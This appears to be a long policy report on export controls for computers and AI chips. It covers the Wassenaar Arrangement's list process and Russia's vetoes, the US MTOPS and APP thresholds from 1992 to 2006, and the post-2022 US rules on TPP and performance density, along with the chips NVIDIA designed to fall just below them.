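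The list puts defined terms in quotation marks and explains them in a 23-page glossary. "Specially designed" appears throughout without quotation marks, so each national authority has to decide what it means. Whether an item counts as specially designed depends partly on what its maker intended, as with the purpose tests in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Equipment designed to link computers also needs a licence if each link carries more than 2 gigabytes per second in one direction, a threshold far below the speed of the links between AI chips. But a note exempts a computer's internal connections and the controllers that attach it to a network, which are the parts that matter most in an AI cluster.

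Some exemptions depend on how a product is used or sold. A computer that is essential to another machine, but is not its principal element, has the same control status as that machine. Computers specially designed to work below −45 °C or above 85 °C need a licence, except those for civil cars, trains and aircraft. Most software that shops sell to the general public is exempt, provided the buyer can install it without much help. The list also includes a warning to exporters not to evade the controls on metals by passing off crude metal as a finished product.

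The threshold for the software and technical knowledge for developing a computer is 24 trillion weighted operations, compared with 70 trillion for the computer itself. A company could therefore need a licence to export a computer's design but not the computer.

The next entry, 4.A.4, covers "neural computers" of any speed. The technical note describes devices that imitate neurons, with hardware that can change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data. A GPU stores a neural network's connections as numbers in memory and changes them by running software, so the entry probably does not cover GPUs, although its name suggests AI chips.

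The list also has three tiers. In the 2022 edition, the basic list of dual-use goods takes up 168 pages, the Sensitive List eight and the Very Sensitive List four. The arrangement has separate criteria for choosing the items in each tier, according to the contents of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018). The higher tiers mainly affect reporting. A US Commerce Department page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes items on the Sensitive List as militarily critical and says the United States has promised to share as much information as possible about their sale to non-members. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) marks the entries that belong to the two higher tiers.

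### From proposal to national law

A change to the lists begins with a proposal from a member. The Experts Group, which handles technical questions about the lists, discusses the proposal and prepares a recommendation. The Plenary, a meeting of all members normally held every December, then decides by consensus. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* that adding a technology can take up to three years. In 2020, members cancelled all their meetings because of COVID-19 and kept the 2019 lists for another year.

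A company only has to follow the new list once its own government has put it into law. The time this takes varies a lot, even within one country. In December 2005 the members agreed on a new formula for measuring computer performance, and the United States put it into effect about four months later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). In December 2009 they raised the threshold for computers, a relaxation that exporters wanted, but this change took the United States more than a year. American law required the president to report to Congress on it, and he did so on 7 February 2011, fourteen months after the plenary, according to the rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

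The European Union is slower than the United States was in 2006, but more regular. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), NTI, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). For the latest update, the table uses AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a German software company. The last column is calculated from the first and third.

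| Plenary, or date of its list | Commission adopted or announced the EU update | EU published it | Days from plenary to publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 November 2023 | 5 September 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 343 |
| 5 December 2024 | 8 September 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 344 |
| 4 December 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 350 |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes about nine months to finish its text of the new control list. The European Parliament and the member governments then have two months to object. Each new EU list takes effect only weeks before the next plenary, so European exporters work from the previous year's list for most of the year. If agreeing to control an AI chip had already taken three years, the chip could be out of date before the EU controlled it.

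### Relaxed and deleted entries

Members also relax and delete entries. Four of the seven clauses in the computer entry now consist only of the words "Not used since" and a year between 1998 and 2015. Members have not reused those clauses' letters, presumably so that references in national laws still point to the right clause.

According to NTI, members relaxed controls on machine tools and gas turbine engines in 2012, and on digital computers and instrumentation tape recorders in 2013. In 2025 they removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems from the lists because they no longer considered these items to have any military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

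Members sometimes keep an entry but narrow it. In 2013 they agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences. The controls covered the knowledge needed to develop such programs, which security researchers also share when they report flaws. In May 2015 the United States proposed rules to implement the agreement, but in March 2016 it acknowledged that members needed to renegotiate the text. By 2022 the list had notes exempting vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber attacks.

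The broad 2013 wording therefore stayed on the list for years after its drawbacks became clear. Because the arrangement has no means of enforcement, the United States could wait to apply it. A party to a binding treaty would have had to either apply a rule it thought harmful or break the treaty.

### What Russia has blocked

Since its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to block several additions to the dual-use list. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders can't compile a full record of the blocked additions, but they can infer most of it from the controls that other members later adopted on their own.

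In one of the clearer cases, members could not reach consensus on quantum computing in 2024 and governments imposed national controls instead, according to NTI. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), a trade publication's report on a European Parliament briefing, gives the others, which include advanced computing chips, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and coatings for high temperatures.

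Accounts differ on how serious the blockage is. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes progress as effectively stalled since 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions in 2025 but that members still made incremental updates. The list supports SIPRI's view, since members agreed on new controls for supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion at the end of 2022, nine months into the war. Russia seems to have blocked additions selectively, and chips were among the technologies it blocked.

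Russia's motive is fairly clear. Its aim, as quoted by CSIS, is to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it", and Russian forces depend on imported electronics. In October 2025, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 weapons Russia had used in one night contained nearly 103,000 foreign components.

### Controls outside the arrangement

Other members responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. France restricted exports of quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology in February 2024. Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway were among those that introduced their own controls by the end of October.

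On 6 September 2024 the United States linked some of these national lists through a new rule. The rule added controls on 24 technologies but let American companies export covered items without applying for a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. A government that copies the American controls therefore gets easier access to American goods. CSIS counted eleven countries that had implemented or announced similar controls, including nine in Europe, Japan and Australia. Each country's eligibility varies by technology, depending on which controls it has adopted.

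The EU had a harder problem, because goods move freely within it. If France controls an item and another EU country does not, a company can send the item there and export it without a licence. More than half of the member states had extra national controls. EU law allows a country to require licences for items on another's national list, but does not oblige it to. The Commission publishes a compilation of these lists so that countries can do this, most recently in July 2026, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reported.

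EU ministers had discussed the problem in May 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported that they were considering a new law to allow controls that the international groups had not formally accepted. In the end the Commission used its existing powers, which allow it to update the EU list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of those groups. On 23 May 2025, all member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) acknowledges that the arrangement had not added the items to its own list.

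That reading of the law is generous, because the arrangement as a whole had made no such decision and Cyprus does not belong to it. Neither the Parliament nor the member governments blocked the regulation, and it took effect on 15 November 2025. It added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, among other items.

These additions have their own "500 series" of entry numbers. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's alert, notes that this was the first time the EU list had included items without international agreement. Britain planned to add similar entries that December. In September 2026 the EU announced another update, which added chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update took effect on 20 November.

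### Whether to give up the consensus rule

Critics of the consensus rule object that it lets Russia block controls on technology that its own army wants. They also consider it slow, since 42 governments must agree at one meeting a year. Some Swedish industry groups have asked the EU to set up a separate export control system. The German engineering association VDMA wants Wassenaar members to apply the controls they have discussed even if Russia vetoes them, partly because the alternative is a different list in every country.

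Effective control of some goods also requires fewer than 42 countries. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, so the Netherlands can restrict their export without help from members such as Argentina or Malta. However, when fewer countries are involved, each is under more pressure. The United States and the Netherlands cooperated on earlier restrictions, but in October 2023 the United States extended its controls to two older generations of ASML machines without Dutch agreement.

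Removing Russia would be difficult because the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would require Russia's consent. Abandoning the arrangement would cause problems for the many countries whose laws rely on its lists. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel use similar lists without being members. CSIS warns that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other members. It also says European governments worry that a smaller group would look like an alliance against China.

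Another argument for keeping the rule is legitimacy. SIPRI points out that the agreed controls do not single out any country and rest on shared security reasons. It fears that controls aimed at particular states would make other governments less willing to accept export controls in general. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) describes multilateral agreement as the best way to build strong controls.

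So far governments have avoided the choice by keeping the shared list and adding controls outside the arrangement. This has worked reasonably well for additions but helps less with deletions, because Russia or any other member can also block the removal of an outdated item from the shared list.

The plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 in Vienna fitted this pattern. Members revised the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the chair's statement did not mention chips or quantum computing. The next plenary was due in December 2026, with South Korea in the chair, and in late November the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still showed the 2025 list as current.

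### A list among suppliers and a treaty among rivals

The arrangement's 30-year record is good evidence that governments can define complicated technology by measurable properties and revise the definitions nearly every year. But its members have mostly been sellers who broadly agreed on which buyers to worry about. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) argues that such cooperation assumes governments know whom to direct controls against, can control transfers of technology, and can define the items. The first assumption would not hold for an agreement between the United States and China on AI chips, since each would mainly want to limit the other.

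The list also has no counting rule, so a licensing office only has to decide whether an item is above or below the control threshold. If American and German officials interpret "specially designed" differently, a company may lose a sale, but neither government has broken an agreement. In a treaty that limited each side's holdings, the same disagreement would lead to an accusation of cheating, as the dispute over the Soviet Union's naval tanks did under the CFE Treaty.

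Russia's conduct since 2022 is the closest the Wassenaar Arrangement has come to negotiation among rivals. The other members could work around Russia's veto because each controls its own exports. Parties to a chip treaty could not work around a veto this way. If one party blocked the addition of a new kind of chip, the others could add it to their own lists, but that would limit only their own chips.

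## Export thresholds for computers from 1992 to 2006

The Wassenaar threshold for computers grew out of a threshold the United States first applied in 1992. American officials raised the US threshold seven times over the next ten years and replaced its unit of measurement in 2006. This is the closest historical precedent for a numerical limit on AI chips. But it applied only to exports, and the officials who ran it increasingly wanted American companies to sell more computers, so not every increase showed that the definition had failed.

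### From a list of machines to a number

The first controls specific to supercomputers used a type list. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main supercomputer makers, agreed to coordinate their exports. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest models and added a new computer if it could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) per second. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to regard the decisions as arbitrary.

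In 1988 the US Commerce Department proposed a public threshold of 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s. In 1991 the two countries replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Commerce Department published the new definition in 1992.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

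The MTOPS figure came from a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). COCOM, the Cold War export control group, adopted it in 1990 to rate small and large computers on the same scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) printed the whole calculation in the rule that replaced CTP for computers.

An exporter began with each arithmetic unit in the computer and worked out how many operations it could perform per second at each word length, meaning the number of bits in each number. The exporter then multiplied each rate by a weight:

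weight = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted as 1, a 32-bit operation as 2/3, a 16-bit operation as 1/2 and an 8-bit operation as 5/12. The unit's score was the highest of the results.

The last step was to add up the units' ratings, with a discount for every unit after the first. If the units shared memory, each additional one counted at 75%. If they had separate memories, the percentage fell as the number of units grew, down to 30% for each one after the 256th. Four units of 1,000 MTOPS with shared memory scored 1,000 + (3 × 750), or 3,250 MTOPS. A machine with 300 units of 1,000 MTOPS, separate memories and fast links scored 143,050 MTOPS, less than half the undiscounted total of 300,000. The discount presumably reflected how hard it is to make many processors work efficiently on one problem. TPP, the current measure for AI chips, has no such discount.

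CTP also reduced the score of a machine with slow links between its processors, but a link speed of 20 million bytes per second was enough for full credit. By 2006 an ordinary gigabit network card could carry about six times as much, so this part of the formula no longer distinguished fast machines from slow ones.

### Seven increases in ten years

From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, and exports there needed no licence. Tier 2 included South America, South-East Asia and several former Eastern bloc countries. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The United States normally refused all sales to Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

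The table shows the levels, in MTOPS, above which an export needed a licence. The figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The report gives both 30,000 and 33,000 for Tier 2 in early 2000. The table uses 33,000 because the next increase started from that figure.

| Date of announcement | Single limit | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
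| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | – | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | – | – |
| October 1995 | – | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | – | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | – | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | – | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | – | Merged with Tier 1 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | – | Merged with Tier 1 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in Tier 3 at first had lower limits than civilian buyers. Their limit was 2,000 MTOPS from 1996 and 6,500 under the changes announced in 1999. The government dropped the distinction in 2000. The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold between October 1995 and January 2002, doubling about every 16 months.

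The reasons for the increases varied. In the early 1990s, workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers) began to count as supercomputers. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit. That September, a government report on promoting exports proposed 2,000 MTOPS. Japan would accept only 1,500, so the United States adopted that figure.

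The Clinton administration defended the increases of 1999 and 2000 by arguing that foreign companies sold comparable machines and that the limits hurt only American companies. The 2002 limit was reportedly based on a single product line, Intel's new Itanium processors. A popular server with 32 of them scored about 190,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 190,000 let American companies sell it to China without a licence.

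### The 1995 study and its two bounds

The increase announced in 1995 had the most analysis behind it. The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart to work out a defensible threshold. The three researchers started from the premise that a threshold makes sense only if some important military problems require very fast computers, hostile countries have the skills to work on those problems, and governments can control the computers.

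They turned these conditions into two bounds for the threshold. The lower bound was the speed below which computers could not be effectively controlled, either because other countries could build them or because they were too small, numerous and widely sold to track. The upper bound was the speed needed for the least demanding military applications that required a computer faster than the lower bound. A threshold above the upper bound would have allowed uncontrolled export of computers fast enough for those applications.

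In mid-1995 the lower bound for the threshold was estimated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research and design applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another group, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. This left a narrow range for the threshold, and the government's limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 was at the top of it, at 7,000.

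However, Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On those figures, within about two years no threshold could be both enforceable and low enough to protect the first group of applications, and by 2000 the same would be true for the second. They recommended reviewing the limits at least once a year. The government next raised them in July 1999, nearly four years later.

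The study's estimates were rough. It took only about three months, and research and visits were just part of the work. Its claim that most military applications were already possible on computers whose export could not be controlled, or soon would be, was explicitly a conjecture. The idea of two bounds is more useful than the estimates because it gives a way to tell when a threshold has stopped working.

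### Joining permitted machines into clusters

The limits applied to individual computers, so a buyer could import several permitted machines and connect them. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate technology transfers to China. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the committee's public report of May 1999 found that Chinese users were joining lower-end machines into clusters to get more computing power. The committee recommended a law requiring tests of computers intended for export that buyers might cluster. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because the final report is classified.

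Clustering was feasible by then. In April 1998, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory built a cluster called Avalon from 70 commercially available processors. The work took four days and cost $150,000, and the cluster scored 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the civilian limit for Tier 3. Programs that constantly exchange data between processors run poorly on clusters with slow networks. But lowering the limit for single machines would not have stopped buyers from reaching the same total performance, because they could have connected more machines.

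A buyer could also import a computer below the limit and add processors later. The 2006 rule barred exporters from using its licence exception for items they knew would raise a computer above the level allowed for the destination. The bar applied only if the exporter knew this, so a buyer who kept quiet about an upgrade could still get the parts.

The best-documented violations concerned who had the computers. Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Sarov reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, after the United States had refused several sales for nuclear purposes. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved the computers to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In another case, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute. The computer went back to the United States in November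 1997. This case fits the Cox Committee's concern about blurred lines between civilian and military users.

Inspections were of limited help. China did not allow checks on exported computers until 1998, and by January 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700 checks, including some on computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, CTP had two main faults by 2006. The first was that it counted short-word operations. Cheap processors had gained special instructions for images and sound, which perform several short operations at once. Suppose an arithmetic unit can do either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations in the same time. Each 16-bit operation counts as half, so the unit scores 4 × 1/2 = 2, twice its score for 64-bit work. The Bureau found that counting short operations overstated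 the scientific capability of such processors by up to a factor of two.

The second fault was that CTP gave similar scores to vector supercomputers and ordinary processors with the same peak speed. Vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, were expensive special-order machines and were much more effective for some scientific and military problems. A limit high enough to exempt ordinary servers from export controls could therefore exempt vector machines as well.

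The new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). Officials based the weights on benchmark tests and described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how non-vector machines performed relative to vector machines. In December 2005, the Wassenaar members agreed on a threshold of 0.75 WT for computers.

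A server might have 32 ordinary processors, each running at 2 billion cycles per second and performing four 64-bit operations per cycle. Each processor would then perform 0.008 trillion operations per second.

| | Ordinary processors | Vector processors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted score of each processor | 0.0024 WT | 0.0072 WT |
| Score of the 32-processor server | 0.0768 WT | 0.2304 WT |
| Processors needed to exceed 0.75 WT | 313 | 105 |

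The weights made it important to define a vector processor precisely. The 2006 rule required at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers (small stores for rows of numbers) of at least 64 elements each. A processor with 63-element registers would count for only a third as much as an otherwise identical one with 64-element registers.

The change also loosened the limit considerably. If CTP had rated each of the ordinary processors at 8,000 MTOPS, the server would have scored 8,000 + (31 × 6,000), or 194,000 MTOPS, and would have needed a licence for China. Its APP was about a tenth of the new threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the rule relaxed the controls and expected applications for fast computers to fall by about 90%. That was only six fewer applications in six months, so the old limit was already affecting very few sales.

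Several other rules contained MTOPS limits, and officials converted them by finding a chip with the right CTP, calculating its APP and rounding up. In one provision 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT, while in another the higher limit of 28,000 MTOPS became only 0.002 WT. CTP and APP rank computers differently, so there was no fixed conversion rate between them.

### The alternatives officials rejected

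Since 1999, officials had considered several replacements for CTP. The simplest was to count the processors in a computer. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, doubted that this would be any more accurate. It pointed out that researchers and industry did not agree on what a processor was. A count would also need exceptions for computers with a few very fast processors or unusual designs.

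Another option was to add memory bandwidth or the speed of the links between processors to the formula. This would have addressed one of the GAO's objections to MTOPS, that it ignored how quickly a computer could retrieve and move data. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected all the alternatives because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. The concern about confidential data is weaker for AI chips, since their makers advertise memory bandwidth, and the 2026 US rule on chip sales to China includes a limit on it.

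Officials could also have controlled the switches, cables and interface cards used to build clusters. Critics replied that these were cheap and available from other countries. According to the GAO, the industry thought only some high-end network equipment could be controlled, because it was proprietary and buyers depended on the manufacturer's support.

A 2001 CSIS report argued that no single parameter adequately measured a system's performance, and recommended abolishing the export limits on computers. Defenders of MTOPS accepted that it was flawed but thought it was better than having no common measure.

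### A poor measure for AI, and a rising threshold

Counting only 64-bit operations made sense in 2006, when officials were worried about scientific simulation, but it is a poor guide to AI work, which mostly uses shorter numbers. An H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and 990 trillion 16-bit ones. APP ignores the 16-bit operations, so the chip scores about 20 WT, or 60 WT if it counts as a vector processor. Under CTP's weights, the 16-bit operations alone would be worth 495 million MTOPS, more than seven times as much as the 64-bit operations. In this respect CTP would have been a better measure of an AI chip, because it included the short operations that AI developers now use. Officials removed those operations from the formula because they inflated the scores of cheap processors.

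The threshold kept rising under the new unit. After the increase agreed in 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) raised the American limit from 8 to 12.5 WT. The limit was 29 WT by 2022 and rose in March 2023 to 70 WT, the figure in the 2022 Wassenaar list. By then it had risen 93-fold in 17 years, doubling about every two and a half years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains the last increase. Servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the newest chips, and banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more database servers. The members chose 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth, so a commercial server determined the threshold, as in 2002. The Bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications.

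### Technical pressure and political choice

Some of the increases were hard to avoid. In 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so a limit still at 7,000 would have applied to many machines sold in ordinary shops. A fixed threshold for AI chips would have the same problem if consumer processors became fast enough. Officials replaced CTP partly because the measure no longer separated the machines they cared about from other machines.

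But officials also chose to give priority to sales. The GAO found that they based the threshold increases on how widely available computers were, without working out which military uses they needed to prevent at each level. The law defined neither "widely available" nor "controllable". In January 2001 Clinton said he wanted to end the controls on fast computers entirely and was keeping them only because the law required it.

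Computers did not become less dangerous as they became more widely available. The designers of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter at the time, had used a Cray supercomputer that scored only 958 MTOPS, and a computer of that speed was still as useful for designing aircraft after faster ones came on the market. Raising the limit could still be reasonable, because a control that nobody can enforce does little good.

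The industry argued that exports paid for the research that kept American companies ahead, and that the armed forces increasingly relied on commercial technology. Opponents such as Senator Jon Kyl replied that the United States should not arm countries that threatened its security. McLoughlin and Fergusson doubted that much revenue was at stake in China, which bought 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004. Applications for licences to export computer equipment, technology and software to China came to only $35 million that year, though the limits had by then risen so far that most sales did not need a licence.

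The parties to an agreement on AI chips would probably have a different aim. If they wanted to prevent anyone from assembling more than a certain amount of computing power outside monitored facilities, cheaper chips would be a reason to keep the threshold where it was or even lower it. The export record is therefore weak evidence of whether governments could keep a threshold in place when they wanted to. The 1995 lower bound also depended on what countries outside the controls could make or buy, so an agreement that included all the main producers could lower it.

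Congress tried to slow the loosening. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and to get a licence if any of four departments objected within ten days. The president could raise that level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months, which Congress later cut to 60 days. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing these provisions. The Commerce Department stopped measuring computers by composite theoretical performance in 2006, but the law still referred to it. When the department raised the limit to 70 WT in 2023, it had to send Congress a report under a provision about adjusting the "composite theoretical performance level".

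## How chipmakers and regulators have responded to US AI chip thresholds since 2022

The Wassenaar threshold for computers counts only 64-bit arithmetic, so it measures AI chips poorly. In October 2022 the United States added an entry for AI chips, 3A090, to its own export control list, mainly to restrict sales to China. It has since rewritten the entry once and repeatedly changed the rules around it. NVIDIA responded to the first two versions by designing chips that fell just outside them.

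### Speed and links together

Under the rule of 7 October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later named TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips. The A100, then NVIDIA's main data-centre chip, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s. The newer H100 far exceeded the score threshold and had links of 900 GB/s.

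Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a designer could avoid the entry by failing either one. NVIDIA's A800, announced in November 2022, was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in March 2023 with the same reduction, and NVIDIA also removed most of its 64-bit speed. Both chips kept their full speed at the arithmetic AI developers use. NVIDIA had a head start because the government had told it by letter in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 needed licences for export to China.

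The rule also applied to foreign factories that used American technology, so a Chinese company could lose access to TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Chinese designers made similar changes. Biren, for example, cut the listed link speed of its BR100 chip from 640 to 576 GB/s.

The CFE Treaty's definition of a tank also required several features at once, but a stricter neighbouring category covered most vehicles that narrowly fell outside the definition. The 2022 chip entry had no such neighbouring category, so it did not cover a chip with links of 599 GB/s, however fast the chip was.

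Link speed matters for large models, but developers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

### Performance density

On 17 October 2023, BIS removed link speed from its export control entry for AI chips. Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. BIS said the new rules reinforced those of 2022, which were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage".

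A threshold for each chip would have had an obvious weakness on its own. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832 and a die (the piece of silicon that holds its circuits) of 814 square millimetres. Suppose a company made the same circuits as four separate chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, and a buyer could connect four of them to get back most of what an H100 can do. BIS therefore added a second measure:

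performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The H100's density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. Each of the four smaller chips would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4. Dividing a chip therefore lowers its TPP but not its density. The rule combined the two measures to create a full licence requirement and a lighter tier for data-centre chips.

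| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which could demand a licence |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which could demand a licence |

The lighter tier covered less powerful chips, much as the heavy armament category covered light tanks. It didn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, so a company could have avoided the controls by dividing the H100 into ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each. Its customers would then have had to connect ten chips to replace one H100, which is slower and costs more.

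A designer could also lower the density by adding unused silicon. BIS limited this by counting only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so adding cheap silicon from an old factory did not lower the density. To stay below the lowest density threshold, a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would have needed about 3,000 square millimetres of modern silicon, more than three times the area of the largest single die that standard equipment can print.

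Within a month of the rule, reports described three new NVIDIA data-centre chips for China that fit within its limits, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 was the most important. It used the H100's full-size die with much of the processor disabled, which lowered its TPP but kept the die area used to calculate performance density large. The TPP and density figures in the table are calculated from the chips' specifications.

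| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density was below the 3.2 threshold for chips with a lower TPP. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, 2% below the same density threshold. The L2 had a TPP of 1,544, which put it outside the entry regardless of its density.

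The H20 has 85% less total processing performance (TPP) than the H100, a much larger reduction than the H800's slower links. But because the new rule no longer covered link speed, NVIDIA restored the links to full speed. It also gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100, which helps most in running a trained model.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a threshold and it still enabled AI, she would restrict exports of it the next day. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without restricting exports of Nvidia's H20.

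### Gaming cards and the marketing test

Most of the entry applied only to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. Without that condition, the density thresholds would have covered many graphics cards, because modern gaming cards have a lot of computing power for the size of their dies. A card for home computers was covered only if its TPP reached 4,800, and even then a seller could use the advance notice procedure instead of applying for a licence.

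NVIDIA's RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card at the time, had a TPP of about 5,284. On 28 December 2023, 72 days after the rule, NVIDIA announced the RTX 4090D for China. It had 14,592 processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the original, and a TPP of about 4,708. Its density was 7.7, well above the 5.92 at which a data-centre chip needed a licence, so the same chip would have been covered in a product for data centres. In January 2025 NVIDIA announced another reduced card for China, the RTX 5090D, with a TPP of about 4,750.

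The marketing test depends partly on the seller's purpose, not the buyer's. NVIDIA's software licence already forbade most use of its gaming cards in data centres, which helped show that it did not market them for data centres. But NVIDIA could not control how buyers used the cards. In late 2023, news reports described workshops in China that removed the processors and memory from RTX 4090 cards and mounted them on boards that fit into servers.

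BIS had practical reasons to accept this gap. Gamers buy millions of cards, and the 1990s had shown that a threshold is hard to maintain once it covers goods sold in ordinary shops. Gaming cards are also less useful in large clusters because they have less memory than data-centre chips and NVIDIA no longer gives them a fast link to other cards.

### A presumption for foreign foundries

A company can apply a performance threshold only if it knows how well the chip performs. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by the foundry TSMC inside an AI processor sold by Huawei, a Chinese company for which TSMC was not allowed to make such chips. The order had reportedly come through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

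The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. It presumed that entry 3A090 covered any logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced technology, and that the designer intended the chip for data centres. The factory needed a licence unless it could overcome the presumption. START I had a similar presumption for large bombers.

The Korean trade reporter 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes three ways to overcome the presumption. The designer could be a company that BIS had approved or authorised. The foundry could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or a BIS-approved packaging company, which mounts dies in a protective case and connects them, could confirm the same thing. BIS (2026) explained in an April notice that companies had to apply to join its approved lists.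 By November the list of packagers had 24 names, including Samsung and five smaller Korean firms.

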